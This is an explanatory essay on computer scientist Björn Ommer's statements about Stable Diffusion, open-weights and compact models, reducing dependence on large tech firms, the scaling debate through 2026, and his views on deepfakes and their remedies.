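# Björn Ommer's public statements on open generative AI and democratizing models

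## Ommer, Stable Diffusion and the German Future Prize nomination

Björn Ommer is a computer scientist at Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich (LMU), where he heads the Computer Vision & Learning Group. His group developed latent diffusion, the method behind Stable Diffusion, which generates images from written descriptions. When Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, anyone could download it for free and run it on a home computer with a good graphics card. In interviews and talks since then, Ommer has argued that compact, openly available models make people and companies less dependent on a few large technology firms for generative AI.

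According to the CV in Deutscher Zukunftspreis' *Democratization of Generative AI* (2024), the German Future Prize's page on his work, Ommer studied computer science in Bonn, received his doctorate from ETH Zurich in 2007 and spent a postdoctoral year at Berkeley. He taught at Heidelberg University from 2009 and has held his chair at LMU since 2021. In January 2024 he joined the Bavarian AI Council, which has advised the state government since 2020. The Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), where Ommer is a principal investigator, reported the appointment in *New Appointment to the Bavarian AI Council* (2024) and attributed his international standing to the diffusion model. He was co-chairing the council by November 2025, as the introduction to LMU Munich's *AI* (2025), an interview with him, shows. He has also been LMU's Chief AI Officer since 1 October 2025. According to MCML's *Björn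 Ommer Appointed LMU Chief AI Officer* (2025), his task is to "help strengthen LMU’s strategic profile" in AI and to expand research and transfer with partners such as the Technical University of Munich.

### How latent diffusion works

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise to images until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to estimate the noise in each noisy version. To create a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps, guided by a text prompt.

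Earlier diffusion models did all of this on pixels, which took a lot of computing power. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) estimated that training the most powerful ones took 150 to 1,000 days on a V100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. Producing 50,000 images with a finished model took about five days on a single A100, a newer chip. They pointed out that most of the bits in a digital image describe imperceptible detail, but the network still had to process every pixel.

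The organisers of the Deutscher Zukunftspreis explain the idea behind latent diffusion with a picture of a dog. The ears, the eyes and the fur on different parts of the body have to fit together, but the curl of each hair does not matter as long as the coat is recognisably short or long, smooth or curly. Latent diffusion therefore splits the job in two. First, a pair of networks called an autoencoder learns to compress images. The encoder turns a picture into a much smaller grid of numbers (the "latent" description), and the decoder rebuilds from that grid a picture that looks the same to a human eye. The diffusion model then trains and works only on these small grids. The decoder turns each finished grid into pixels in a single pass, filling in fine details such as individual hairs.

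The saving comes from processing fewer numbers. According to the *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card* from CompVis, the name under which Ommer's group publishes its code, the encoder in the first version of Stable Diffusion shrinks height and width by a factor of eight and keeps four values per cell. A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers, while its latent description has 64 × 64 × 4, or 16,384, one forty-eighth as many. The training objective barely changes. The network minimises ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖², the squared difference between the noise ε that the program added and the network's estimate of it, given the noisy description z_t at step t. A pixel-based model uses the noisy image itself in place of z_t. A separate network, the text encoder, processes the prompt and passes its output to the denoising network.

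Rombach and his co-authors deliberately kept the compression mild because earlier two-stage methods had compressed images so heavily that quality suffered. The resulting model was still small. The original code repository's README file, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, lists 860 million parameters for the denoising network, 123 million for the text encoder, and a minimum requirement of a graphics card with 10 gigabytes of memory. By the time Stability AI, the London start-up that backed the model, published its launch post, *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, the requirement had fallen to 6.9 gigabytes, which graphics cards for home computers could provide.

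All of these figures are for running a finished model. Training one still required a very large machine, even with the efficient method.

### Who built and released the model

Ommer, LMU and the prize organisers use the name Stable Diffusion for both the method, which the researchers published in December 2021, and the trained model, which appeared in August 2022. The model had more contributors than the method.

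The method has five authors. Robin Rombach and Andreas Blattmann contributed equally and are listed first, followed by Dominik Lorenz, Patrick Esser and Ommer, who supervised the research. Esser worked for Runway, a company that makes AI tools for creative work, and the other four gave LMU and Heidelberg as their affiliation. According to Mrs Justice Joanna Smith's High Court judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), an English copyright and trade mark case over Stable Diffusion, CompVis published its source code and the weights of its own latent diffusion model on 21 December 2021. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the code can't produce anything useful without them. CompVis released an updated version in April 2022. Both sides in the case agreed that Stability AI had no responsibility for that model.

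Stable Diffusion came out of an agreement between Rombach and Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and its chief executive at the time. According to the judge, the agreement gave Rombach and another CompVis researcher access to a computing cluster that the company had from Amazon Web Services. Esser and Rombach led the project, and Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* and the model card both name them. Stability AI also credited its own generative AI team and EleutherAI, a research community. The training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of images and captions from the web compiled by the non-profit LAION. According to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website*, the team used human ratings to select a more attractive subset of that collection.

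Rombach and Esser reported in the model card that training took 150,000 hours of A100 time, on 32 machines with eight of these chips each. Spread over 256 chips, that is roughly 24 days, which fits Stability AI's statement that the model was trained "over the last month" on its cluster of 4,000 A100s. The run therefore used about a sixteenth of the cluster. That much computing power is modest for a large technology firm but far more than a home user or most companies could assemble. The developers wrote in the README that "a generous compute donation from Stability AI" and support from LAION had made the training possible.

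Stability AI announced the release in two stages, to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and to the public on 22 August, according to the French AI news site ActuIA. Ommer's group, CompVis, published the code and weights. Its GitHub repository dates from 10 August, according to Ecosyste.ms, and it hosts the public weights under its own name on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

The weights carry the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, which allows commercial use and redistribution but prohibits certain harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to pass on the terms too. Strictly, open source means code that people are free to use, change and share, so a licence that restricts use does not qualify. Stable Diffusion is more exactly described as "open weights", meaning trained weights that anyone can download and run under whatever licence comes with them. Ommer, LMU and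 several of the juries and partners who have praised the model still call it "open source". Although the licence allows commercial use, the developers described the model as intended for research only, and in the README they advised against building products on the weights without further safety mechanisms.

With so many contributors, a dispute over credit soon followed. Later in 2022, Runway published version 1.5 of the model on Hugging Face, and Stability AI asked the platform to take it down, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, opened a public thread about the request, titled *Report : Legal issue(s)*. Runway's chief executive replied there, thanking Stability AI for the "compute donation" and saying that Esser and Rombach had developed Stable Diffusion. Stability AI withdrew the request.

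Ommer himself complained to *Forbes* in 2023 that Stability AI, as far as he knew, had been unaware of the work when his group did it: "They jumped on this wagon only later on." He added that a company with a large press department can "rebrand history in your interest". Mostaque replied that Stability AI had repeatedly and publicly called itself a collaborator alongside LMU and Runway, according to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023). The High Court's chronology supports Ommer on the method, but his account is too narrow for the model that the public downloaded, which was trained on Stability AI's cluster. PetaPixel's *Stability AI, Makers of Stable Diffusion, Could Be in Huge Trouble* (2024) reports that Rombach, Blattmann and Lorenz all went to work for Stability AI and had left by March 2024.

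### LMU's account in 2022 and in 2024

Ommer was more generous to the start-up in LMU Munich's first press release, *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022), published on 1 September, ten days after the public launch. LMU stated that the model had been trained on Stability AI's servers, and Ommer said that the "additional computing power and the extra training examples" had turned it into one of the most powerful image generators. LMU did not name Runway, although Esser appears in the list of authors at the end.

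The release is mostly about creativity. Ommer recommended the model to lay people without artistic talent, computing skills or special hardware, and said it "removes a barrier to ordinary people expressing their creativity". Professional artists could also use it to turn an idea quickly into several drafts. The researchers expected such tools to change picture-making as thoroughly as word processing had changed writing. LMU stressed that the model was free and needed no supercomputer, but presented this as a convenience for users. The release does not mention large technology firms.

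In LMU Munich's *Björn Ommer nominated for Deutscher Zukunftspreis* (2024), dated 11 September, the university said that generative AI needs very large neural networks, which only large tech corporations have the resources to develop further. In LMU's English version, Ommer said, "we want to dissolve the resulting dependencies". He wanted models that work just as well but need much less computing power to run. The nominees went further in their own description of the project, which the prize organisers published below their own presentation. They wrote that control over generative AI had been "in the hands of a few foreign companies", most of them American, and that the chair had "therefore" set out to democratise it.

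That "therefore" deserves some caution, because it gives the original research a motive that is hard to find in the texts of the time. The word "democratizing" does date from the 2021 paper, where Rombach and his co-authors used it to head a passage giving two reasons for reducing the computing resources diffusion models need. Only a small fraction of the research field had the resources to train them, which also left a large carbon footprint, and even a finished model took a lot of computing to run. Neither reason concerns foreign suppliers, and the 2022 press release doesn't mention them.

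The change came by November 2023 at the latest. In an LMU Munich interview, *We are not taking part in the scaling race with our algorithms* (2023), Ommer said that anyone who has to send sensitive data to the large AI companies becomes dependent on them. He also named democratising foundation models (broadly trained models that users can adapt to many tasks) as one of the goals behind Stable Diffusion. The theme therefore did not originate with the prize, though a national prize sponsored by a federal ministry was a good place to raise it.

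### The nomination and its outcome

The Deutscher Zukunftspreis, or German Future Prize, is a 250,000-euro award given by the President of Germany for technical, engineering or scientific achievements, including software, that clearly advance the state of the art and are already in practical use. Candidates cannot apply themselves. Leading German scientific institutions, trade associations and foundations propose projects, and a ten-member jury assesses their scientific achievement and economic significance. The Federal Ministry of Education and Research submitted Ommer's project under the title "Democratization of Generative AI – Stable Diffusion from Development to Practice". The organisers presented it as one of three finalists at the Deutsches Museum in Munich on 11 September 2024.

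Ommer was the project's spokesperson. His co-nominee, Anna Lukasson-Herzig, represented the "practice" in the title. She is an engineer and former management consultant who founded nyris in 2015 and runs it. The company sells visual search to industry. When a machine breaks down, a technician photographs the faulty part and the software finds it in the manufacturer's catalogue. On the prize page, the nominees reported that identifying a part took a few seconds in tests, down from an average of about 20 minutes.

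Such a search engine has to learn from pictures of every part in the catalogue, but hardly any pictures exist for most spare parts. Manufacturers do have CAD data, the digital technical drawings. According to the prize organisers, nyris used Stable Diffusion to turn these drawings into large numbers of photorealistic images in varied lighting, and trained its search engine on them.

In its own announcement of the nomination, nyris (2024) was more tentative. It wrote that it can produce photorealistic models from CAD data for customers who lack images, and that Stable Diffusion "offers interesting potential" for customers whose images are poor. nyris had also won a European grant for its synthetic-image pipeline in 2021, before Stable Diffusion existed, so it probably added the model to a system it was already building. How much of the time saving comes from Stable Diffusion is unclear. The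 case is still an apt example of what Ommer has in mind, because a medium-sized German company took a model it had not paid to train and used it to work on its own problem.

The prize page gives a simpler account of who created Stable Diffusion than the 2022 documents do. The organisers call it a model "developed at LMU", and the nominees attribute it to "the Ommer Chair". The page does not mention Stability AI, Runway or LAION. Its account is fair for the method, apart from Esser's share. For the trained model, it leaves out the company that supplied the computing power, and so omits that a project about independence from large computing resources had needed a wealthy sponsor to get started.

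At the end of September 2024, Ommer won the main prize in the "Innovation" category of the newspaper *WELT*'s German AI Award. The jury's reasons were close to the argument of the Future Prize nomination. LMU Munich's *Björn Ommer receives the German AI Award* (2024) reported that the jury credited Stable Diffusion with democratising generative AI because it was so compact and powerful that users no longer needed expensive large computers, and because it was accessible to all as open-source software.

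The President was to present the Future Prize in Berlin on 27 November 2024. The other two finalists were teams from Infineon, which had entered chips that save energy in large electric drives, and OSRAM, which had entered an intelligent LED technology. The Deutscher Zukunftspreis lists the LED project, "Digital light", as the 2024 winner and "Democratization of Generative AI" as a nominee.

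## The argument that compact open models reduce dependence on large firms

Ommer gave the fullest version of his case in his interview with LMU Munich on 13 November 2023, ten months before the prize nomination. The steps are scattered over several answers, and he filled some of them in later. In order, with LMU's English wording where there are quotation marks, they are:

1. Scaling (improving models by making them larger and training them with more data and computing power) leaves generative AI to a few firms. In LMU's *What AI can really do* (2024), a collection of statements by its researchers dated 9 December, Ommer said that for a long time only the big tech companies could use the technology, because running the models took "huge computing capacities", as training them did.
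2. Those firms decide who gets access, and they receive their users' data. In November 2023 he called them "gatekeepers" and said that their small print usually lets them use whatever customers enter, for example to train their models.
3. A model that took enormous computing power to train can still be lean enough to run on ordinary hardware afterwards. He said this in November 2023, and on 10 November 2025 he told LMU Munich that the goal for Stable Diffusion had been local use on smartphones.
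4. If the model is open, the costly training has to happen only once. Others can then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of their own data, without sharing that data with companies overseas (November 2023).
5. So dependence falls. In November 2025 he listed the gains from running models locally as less "dependency on foreign cloud providers", better data protection and more sovereignty.

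Ommer says "open source" in the fourth step, but the argument needs only open weights and a licence that allows people to adapt them. The conclusion also covers dependence on both large firms and foreign suppliers. Ommer switches between the two, although reducing one may not reduce the other.

### The medical example

In 2023, Ommer illustrated the argument with an example from medicine. A clinic that wants a model's help with diagnoses has to give it patient data. If the model runs only on the provider's computers, the clinic must send sensitive records to the provider and rely on the provider's processors for every query. With a compact open model, the clinic can download the weights, fine-tune them on its own records and run the result on a machine in the building, so no record leaves the clinic and nobody outside can switch the model off.

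The complaint about small print is the weaker part of the argument, because a contract can forbid a provider to train on a customer's data. The records would still be on someone else's computers, which running the model locally avoids. But the clinic would then have to buy graphics cards, prepare the records, check that the fine-tuned model is reliable, and start again when a better base model comes out. This is probably manageable for a university hospital but not for a small practice. Ommer addressed his recommendation to "local companies with lots of proprietary data", a narrower group than the slogan about democratizing suggests.

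LMU's hospital already uses specialised models routinely. In the 2024 collection, the radiology researchers Clemens Cyran and Michael Ingrisch described algorithms that look for bone fractures, lung metastases, and breast and prostate cancer. At that year's Oktoberfest, an algorithm checked CT scans for bleeding inside the skull, and in an accompanying trial, using it as a second reader significantly raised diagnostic confidence. Neither researcher mentioned where the software runs or whether it is open, so the example supports the case for specialised models more than the case for open ones.

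The third premise also holds best for narrow tasks. In a white paper, Bundesdruckerei, the German state's security printer, wrote that small language models trained on specific data can match or beat much larger ones on defined tasks, while large models handle a broad range of tasks without extra training. Ommer made a similar distinction in November 2025, when he said that nobody needs a model with many billions of parameters to dictate an email on a phone.

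The German federal administration provides some evidence on dependence itself. Öffentliche IT, a research centre for government computing, studied the administration's language models in November 2025 and judged the risk to digital sovereignty manageable. The models mostly run on the government's own hardware, and no outside supplier is essential for running or developing the applications. The researchers also gave a reason missing from Ommer's argument, which is that staff can replace one model with another with low to moderate effort, or choose among several that are good enough. A downloaded model gives its user little long-term independence unless somebody keeps producing alternatives.

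### Three meanings of "democratizing"

In *Democratising AI*, Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) distinguished four meanings of "democratizing" AI: letting more people use a model, letting more people develop it further, sharing the profits, and giving more people a say in how developers build and govern it. These goals sometimes conflict and someone has to decide between them, so they warned against confusing democratization with accessibility and gave governance the principal role.

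In December 2024, Ommer defined democratizing AI as making models "so compact that they can be used on affordable consumer hardware", without costly data centres. This definition concerns use, but he added that start-ups, companies and researchers can freely build on such models. His premises support both wider use and wider development, because more people can run a small model and published weights let them change it.

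The premises don't support the third meaning. Whoever trains the base model chooses the data, the filters and the licence. The people who downloaded Stable Diffusion had no part in choosing its training images. They are free to retrain their own copy or use another model, but that gives them no say in how the base model is made. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argued in *Democratic AI is Possible* that democratizing AI effectively requires democratic governance. One of their examples of a first step was Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, an experiment which shows that a company can involve the public while keeping its weights closed.

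Ommer is more specific about democratization than many people in his field. He names a means, compact open models, and a goal, less dependence on large firms. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) found that 59% of the sampled papers that used the word did not explain how democratization would happen, and 75% gave no goal. The goals that were given were mainly wider access and use. In MCML's film *Björn Ommer* (April 2026), he said that AI should empower everyone, "not just those with the most computing power".

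He came closer to the question of ownership on 26 May 2025, in his opening keynote at re:publica, a conference on digital society in Berlin. The organisers' announcement, re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Björn Ommer* (2025), promised a discussion of how to conceive of generative AI as "a common good that is affordable and available to everyone". MCML's *Björn Ommer Delivers Keynote at re:publica 2025* (2025) summarised the talk as a call for a new mindset to secure European sovereignty in AI and benefit everybody. Both descriptions are the institutions' wording. Five weeks later, the abstract of his talk at a Munich festival, Festival der Zukunft's *Generative AI* (2025), described generative AI as turning intelligence into "a commodity". Ommer used that word himself in the November interview.

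Ommer keeps returning to two qualities, low price and wide availability. A common good, which belongs to everybody, can have both, but so can a commodity, which people buy from whoever sells it. A large firm could provide both by selling cheap access to its own closed model, and its customers would be as dependent as before. Wikimedia Deutschland, the German association that supports Wikipedia, was sceptical that generative AI could be a common good at all. It raised the question in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Freies Wissen*, published in September 2025, under a chapter heading that translates as "No real openness in prospect".

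### Who pays for the first training run

The fourth premise is a good reason to share a model, but someone still has to pay for the training that happens "only once". Stability AI paid for Stable Diffusion's training. Training also has to be repeated, because models become outdated and each new generation needs another large run.

A small model is also not necessarily cheap to train. In slides from April 2026, Fraunhofer IIS (2026), a German research institute that works on language models, compared the GPU hours used to train several open models. It said an hour on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, cost about 2 euros in Germany. The last column of the table multiplies the hours by that price, treating all chips as equal.

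| Model | Parameters | GPU hours | Cost at 2 euros an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 405 billion | 30.8 million | 61.6 million euros |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 2.78 million | 5.6 million euros |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Meta) | 8 billion | 1.46 million | 2.9 million euros |
| Teuken (German-led) | 7 billion | 0.81 million | 1.6 million euros |

These figures leave out experiments and preliminary studies. Even so, the small Llama took more than half as many hours as DeepSeek V3, which has 84 times as many parameters. The number of parameters largely determines what hardware a user needs, but it is a poor guide to what the developer spent. Stable Diffusion's 150,000 hours would cost about 300,000 euros at the same price. A well-funded research group might be able to afford that once, but few could afford it for every new model.

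When the LMU interviewer objected in 2023 that users of his models would still not be completely independent, Ommer conceded the problem. "And that is the crux of the matter," he replied, and called for a centralised computing infrastructure in Germany. He compared the situation with Germany's recent dependence on "a single external supplier in the energy sector", evidently meaning Russian gas, and asked where the country would be if it relied on private companies overseas for its growing computing needs. Earlier, in June 2023, he had discussed the importance of computing power in the EU with *Manager Magazin*, according to MCML's *Björn Ommer on the Future of AI in Europe* (2023).

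The comparison with gas suits cloud services better than open models. Gas and cloud computing both need continuous supply, which the supplier can stop at any time. Once a model's weights have been downloaded, the supplier can withhold only later versions. Data centres fall in between, because their owners keep the chips they have but will want newer ones. Ommer cited the American ban on exporting Nvidia's best chips to China as a sign of how important computing power had become. A German public data centre that relied on Nvidia chips would be exposed to the same kind of decision.

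He has also supported public efforts to train models. At the DLD conference in Munich in January 2025, he said Germany had to "build up the critical expertise" for AI development, and he praised the Bavarian government for building a foundation model, according to the summary in DLD's *Building a New Foundation Model*. A German research consortium has since produced an open language model, Soofi S. Ermisch (2026) reports in *AI made in Germany* that up to 1,024 graphics processors worked on it at once in a Munich data centre that started up in March 2026. The consortium published the training data and method as well as the weights, and companies can run the model on their own hardware. This is much of what Ommer had asked for, except that the computing power, though from Germany this time, again came from a company. The data centre belongs to Deutsche Telekom, which is a very large firm.

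In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, West and Whittaker (2023) saw a general problem with how people apply the promises of open-source software to AI. A programmer can change and rebuild open-source software on a laptop, but AI needs costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies", as they pointed out in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes on his technology blog. A firm can give away a model and still own the data centres where others train and run their own models. In the version that *Nature* published in November 2024, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they added that claims about openness often lead people to overlook concentration in both the development and the deployment of large-scale AI.

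Ommer's partial answer to this criticism depends more on models being compact than on their being open. A company that can run a model on its own computer doesn't need a large firm's data centre to deploy it. The criticism still holds for developing models, and Ommer more or less accepts it when he calls for public computing infrastructure.

### Whether size still matters

Ommer has also argued that making models larger was ceasing to improve them, which would shrink the large firms' advantage. In November 2023 he said AI had reached an "inflection point" and models were "no longer getting more intelligent simply by being scaled up". That December the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* presented him as an opponent of the trend toward larger models who wanted them "smaller but smarter", in the words of MCML's *How a Munich AI Professor Fights Against the Megalomania of the Industry* (2023). An undated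 episode of the Eye on AI podcast featuring him has a chapter called "The Future of AI and the Fallacy of Scaling".

When LMU asked him in November 2025 what had happened since, he answered that "precisely these dynamics" were unfolding. He said that even large companies could no longer afford to keep enlarging their models, that progress required genuinely new data, and that content owners were suing. By 20 May 2026 his emphasis had changed. *Artificial intelligence is like electricity* (Lüber, 2026), the English version of an interview for deutschland.de, quotes him as saying that large language models "benefit from being fed more and more data". He said that Germany might not be well placed in the race for computing power, but that it didn't have to join and could concentrate on industrial AI, which needs specific data and expert knowledge. His 2026 claim that Germany could do well without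 joining the race is easier to defend than his 2023 claim that the race was leading nowhere.

OpenAI's figures from November 2026 count against the earlier one. On 22 November, its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

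Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. The annual fall in perplexity, e raised to the power of the loss, therefore rose from about 2% to about 14%.

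The slow years fit Ommer's 2023 statement fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training and from reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The exception was GPT-4.5, which was larger and predicted text better. The slow years may also be a weak test of the statement, because OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, according to gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Pretraining still had room to improve in November 2025, when Ommer said he saw his expectations coming true, and three months later it was improving faster than at any time in the record.

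OpenAI's gains probably came from both size and better methods, though its chart isn't enough to tell. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computing power used in training. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its technical problems, applied two years of accumulated research, and then trained larger models with computing power it already had. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains why the two causes are hard to separate: many new methods bring substantial gains only in large training runs. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. A university group could therefore have the same idea as OpenAI and gain almost nothing from it.

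Pretraining loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stressed this when he published Anthropic's own loss curve in December. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Models can therefore improve a great deal without a better base, which could help people who can't afford pretraining, but computing power still mattered. The research group Epoch AI found that capabilities began to accelerate when developers were using both more reinforcement learning and more computing power to run their models.

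Ommer's hope for "fewer but more carefully chosen data" has firmer support, at least for small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small language models with different combinations of public training recipes and datasets from between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. However, the datasets had also grown, from about nine billion tokens to scrapes of the whole internet, so the better datasets were not smaller. Patel and Han also suspect that large models gain less from careful selection. Strict filtering leaves so little text that a large model has to go over it dozens of times, which gives worse results than training on a bigger, messier collection. Careful selection therefore helps most with the small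 models Ommer wants to build, but may do little to help them catch up with the largest ones.

Ommer's argument can still hold if large models perform better, because a small model only has to be good enough for a particular job. But if large models keep improving, users who insist on independence from large firms will give up more and more quality.

### Open models in 2026

Ommer usually speaks of open and compact models together, as Stable Diffusion was both, but a model can be open without being compact. In late October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone take up about 1,000 gigabytes, a hundred times the memory of the graphics card that the first Stable Diffusion required. A company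 that downloads Large 4 can keep it even if Mistral withdraws it. But running the model requires a powerful server or cloud capacity, so the third premise fails for most users.

Amazon released Ergo, also with open weights, on 1 December. It is cheaper to use than the best closed models but weaker. It may be an excellent bargain for simple, repetitive work but a poor one for difficult programming. A low price doesn't show that a model will fit on a home computer.

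Amazon, which developed Ergo, is one of the large firms. Companies that download Ergo can keep it and fine-tune it on their own data, but they have no say in whether Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo's successor.

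## What Ommer says about deepfakes and other misuse

People who can download and adapt a model can also use it to harm others, and the developer cannot stop them. Ommer discussed this at length on 5 June 2024, four days before the European election, at an online event of the German Ethics Council, which advises parliament and the government. The event was about AI images and political opinion, including deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic or altered images, videos or recordings that show something that did not happen. The transcript, Deutscher Ethikrat's *Macht und Bilder* (2024), is in German and is not verbatim, because the council edited it for readability.

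### Old problems under a magnifying glass

Ommer's main claim was that generative AI is a "magnifying glass" (*Vergrößerungsglas*) for existing problems that society had neglected. He said that people have faked photographs for as long as photography has existed. He also showed a video of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that somebody had slowed down, without AI, to make her look old and feeble-minded.

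Ommer said much the same about false news. He argued that people already trusted sources that did not deserve it, and that some individuals reached more people than the evening news without being bound by a press code. Algorithms that reward attention then amplified whatever divided people. He hoped generative AI would help by tailoring more complex and balanced messages to small groups. He knew his audience would think first of propaganda, but said nobody needs such advanced technology to polarise people. That is true, though propagandists may still use it if it makes their work cheaper.

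His second claim was that a single image is not enough to show that it is genuine. Nobody can verify a tiny, blurred picture from a war zone just by looking at it harder. His example was flight MH17, the airliner shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Establishing the truth in that case meant comparing many images and questioning eyewitnesses. Ommer thought that people had wrongly taken photographs for raw reality, though they had always known that a text is somebody's account. Anyone can typeset a convincing scientific paper, but publishers vouch for the real ones, and false text on the internet has not stopped people from believing what they read. He wanted trust in pictures to work the same way, through publishers and media companies with a reputation to lose.

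This requires people to be careful, but Ommer cited a 2024 survey by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, which suggests that many don't see the need. In his summary, 85% of people considered online disinformation a big problem and 70% saw a danger that it would influence others, but only 16% thought they were at risk themselves.

### The replies from Herzog and Lischka

When the moderator, Judith Simon, asked whether the danger was new, Ommer said he was worried but that blaming the new technology alone was too simple. He said foreign actors had already spent heavily to interfere in an American presidential campaign. If someone put his head on another picture, he added, it would be secondary to him whether they had used Photoshop or something newer.

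Lisa Herzog, a political philosopher at the University of Groningen, replied that trust suffers much more if any teenager can make a fake at home on a phone than if well-funded groups occasionally make one. Trust is easy to destroy and hard to rebuild, and the mere possibility of a fake can make people doubt genuine pictures. Her objection is a good one, because Ommer's example of foreign actors shows only that determined, wealthy deceivers always had the means, while the effort used to deter other people. Making a capable model small enough for a home computer removes much of that effort, whatever the user's intentions.

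Juliane Lischka, professor of digital journalism at the University of Hamburg, described a study in which fact-checkers said they did not yet consider deepfakes a major problem in politics. They had more trouble with genuine videos taken out of context, such as films of empty hospital wards that people shared during the pandemic as proof that there was no virus. These findings support Ommer, but in an experiment she described, people who learned they had just watched a deepfake became less certain about the truth of media content in general. She feared a public that doubts everything and can no longer form political opinions.

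Lischka also denied that individuals could do the checking. The German population averaged about 13 out of 30 points on a media literacy test. Professional fact-checkers may watch a video up to 100 times, measure shadows and look up old weather records. She wanted international networks of specialists to do this work. Ommer agreed that media literacy was not enough, but he thought the problem was partly ethical, because people also choose and share what confirms their opinions, sometimes knowing that it distorts the truth.

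His comparison with text is a reasonable answer to Lischka's fear, because readers who distrust pictures in general can still trust a particular newspaper. It works less well for people who can't afford a newspaper. Herzog pointed out that journalism of the traditional standard is increasingly behind paywalls, although Germany still has its public broadcasters. The comparison also works less well for an eyewitness's phone recording, which has no publisher to vouch for it.

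### Which remedies he trusts

Ommer was "very careful" (in translation) about relying on technology to find fakes. Many pictures are too small or too isolated to check, and a detector is no use against a genuine picture with a false caption. The Bundestag's technology assessment office took a similar view in *Rechtliche und gesellschaftliche Herausforderungen und Potenziale von Deepfakes* (Madeira and Albrecht, 2025), noting that detectors often recognise only certain kinds of deepfake and that forgers can use detectors to improve their work. Ommer still wanted AI to filter out the most disturbing material, so that fewer people have to look at it all day, though he expected many false alarms.

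He objected more generally to watermarks on synthetic images and other rules that depend on the cooperation of the people they regulate. He thought such rules worked with large firms that want to make money in Europe, but not with people who deliberately spread deepfakes, many of whom he considered criminals. Herzog had suggested banning deepfakes for six weeks before elections. Ommer answered that Russia had ignored demands not to invade Ukraine and would care even less about a ban on "a few pixels" (in translation).

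Ommer preferred criminal penalties for such cases. He recalled an American case, from before the new generative AI, in which someone had manipulated a picture of a classmate and the law had offered little help because these were "only pictures" (in translation). He also wanted faster enforcement, since harmful material often stays online after people report it, or reappears faster than platforms remove it. He argued that it makes sense to set limits on services that can instantly reach millions, because they have power like that of the press.

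Finally, he suggested reversing the use of watermarks by having media companies mark their authentic material. This fits his objection to ordinary watermarks, because only honest publishers need to cooperate, and they have every reason to do so. Madeira and Albrecht warn that malicious actors can tamper with these marks too.

Ommer admitted that criminals are hard to pursue, and harder still when they are abroad. Madeira and Albrecht, who updated their legal findings in August 2025, found gaps in German criminal law on sexual deepfakes of adults, which legislators can close. They also found that many deepfakes come from abroad, that evidence is hard to obtain, and that victims often report that the authorities are reluctant to prosecute. A prosecutor in Munich can do little against an anonymous offender overseas, just as an election ban can do little against Russia. Penalties are more likely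 to work against offenders within reach, such as a classmate.

### Did his chair withhold the trained model?

Ommer told the Deutscher Ethikrat audience that, because of the risk of misuse, his research group had not released the trained model when it developed Stable Diffusion. He said companies had then gone ahead "a bit quickly" (in translation), and that for others money was involved.

The release record contradicts this. His group, CompVis, offers four training versions of Stable Diffusion's weights on its Hugging Face page, and it had released weights of its own models before that. In July 2022, for example, Rombach and colleagues announced weights for another image generator, downloadable from the Ommer lab's website.

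Ommer had given a different account the year before. In an April interview, re:publica's *#rp23 keynote speaker Björn Ommer* (2023), he explained why he and his team had made Stable Diffusion open source. He said that when "we published" it, the images were not yet good enough for people to commonly take them for real, so it seemed the right time to open up the research and make the public aware of the possible consequences. Three months later, LMU's *Structures in the fog* (2023) reported that his team had decided to make the AI available to anyone, with source code and "even ready-made apps for ordinary home computers", which need the model's weights to work.

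The 2024 statement may have lost a qualification in editing. Ommer may also have meant that his chair did not decide to release the August 2022 model, which Stability AI announced and which had been trained on its cluster. He may even have wanted to wait. None of this explains why the weights are on his own group's page. The statement is better evidence of his worries in 2024 than of his chair's actions in 2022.

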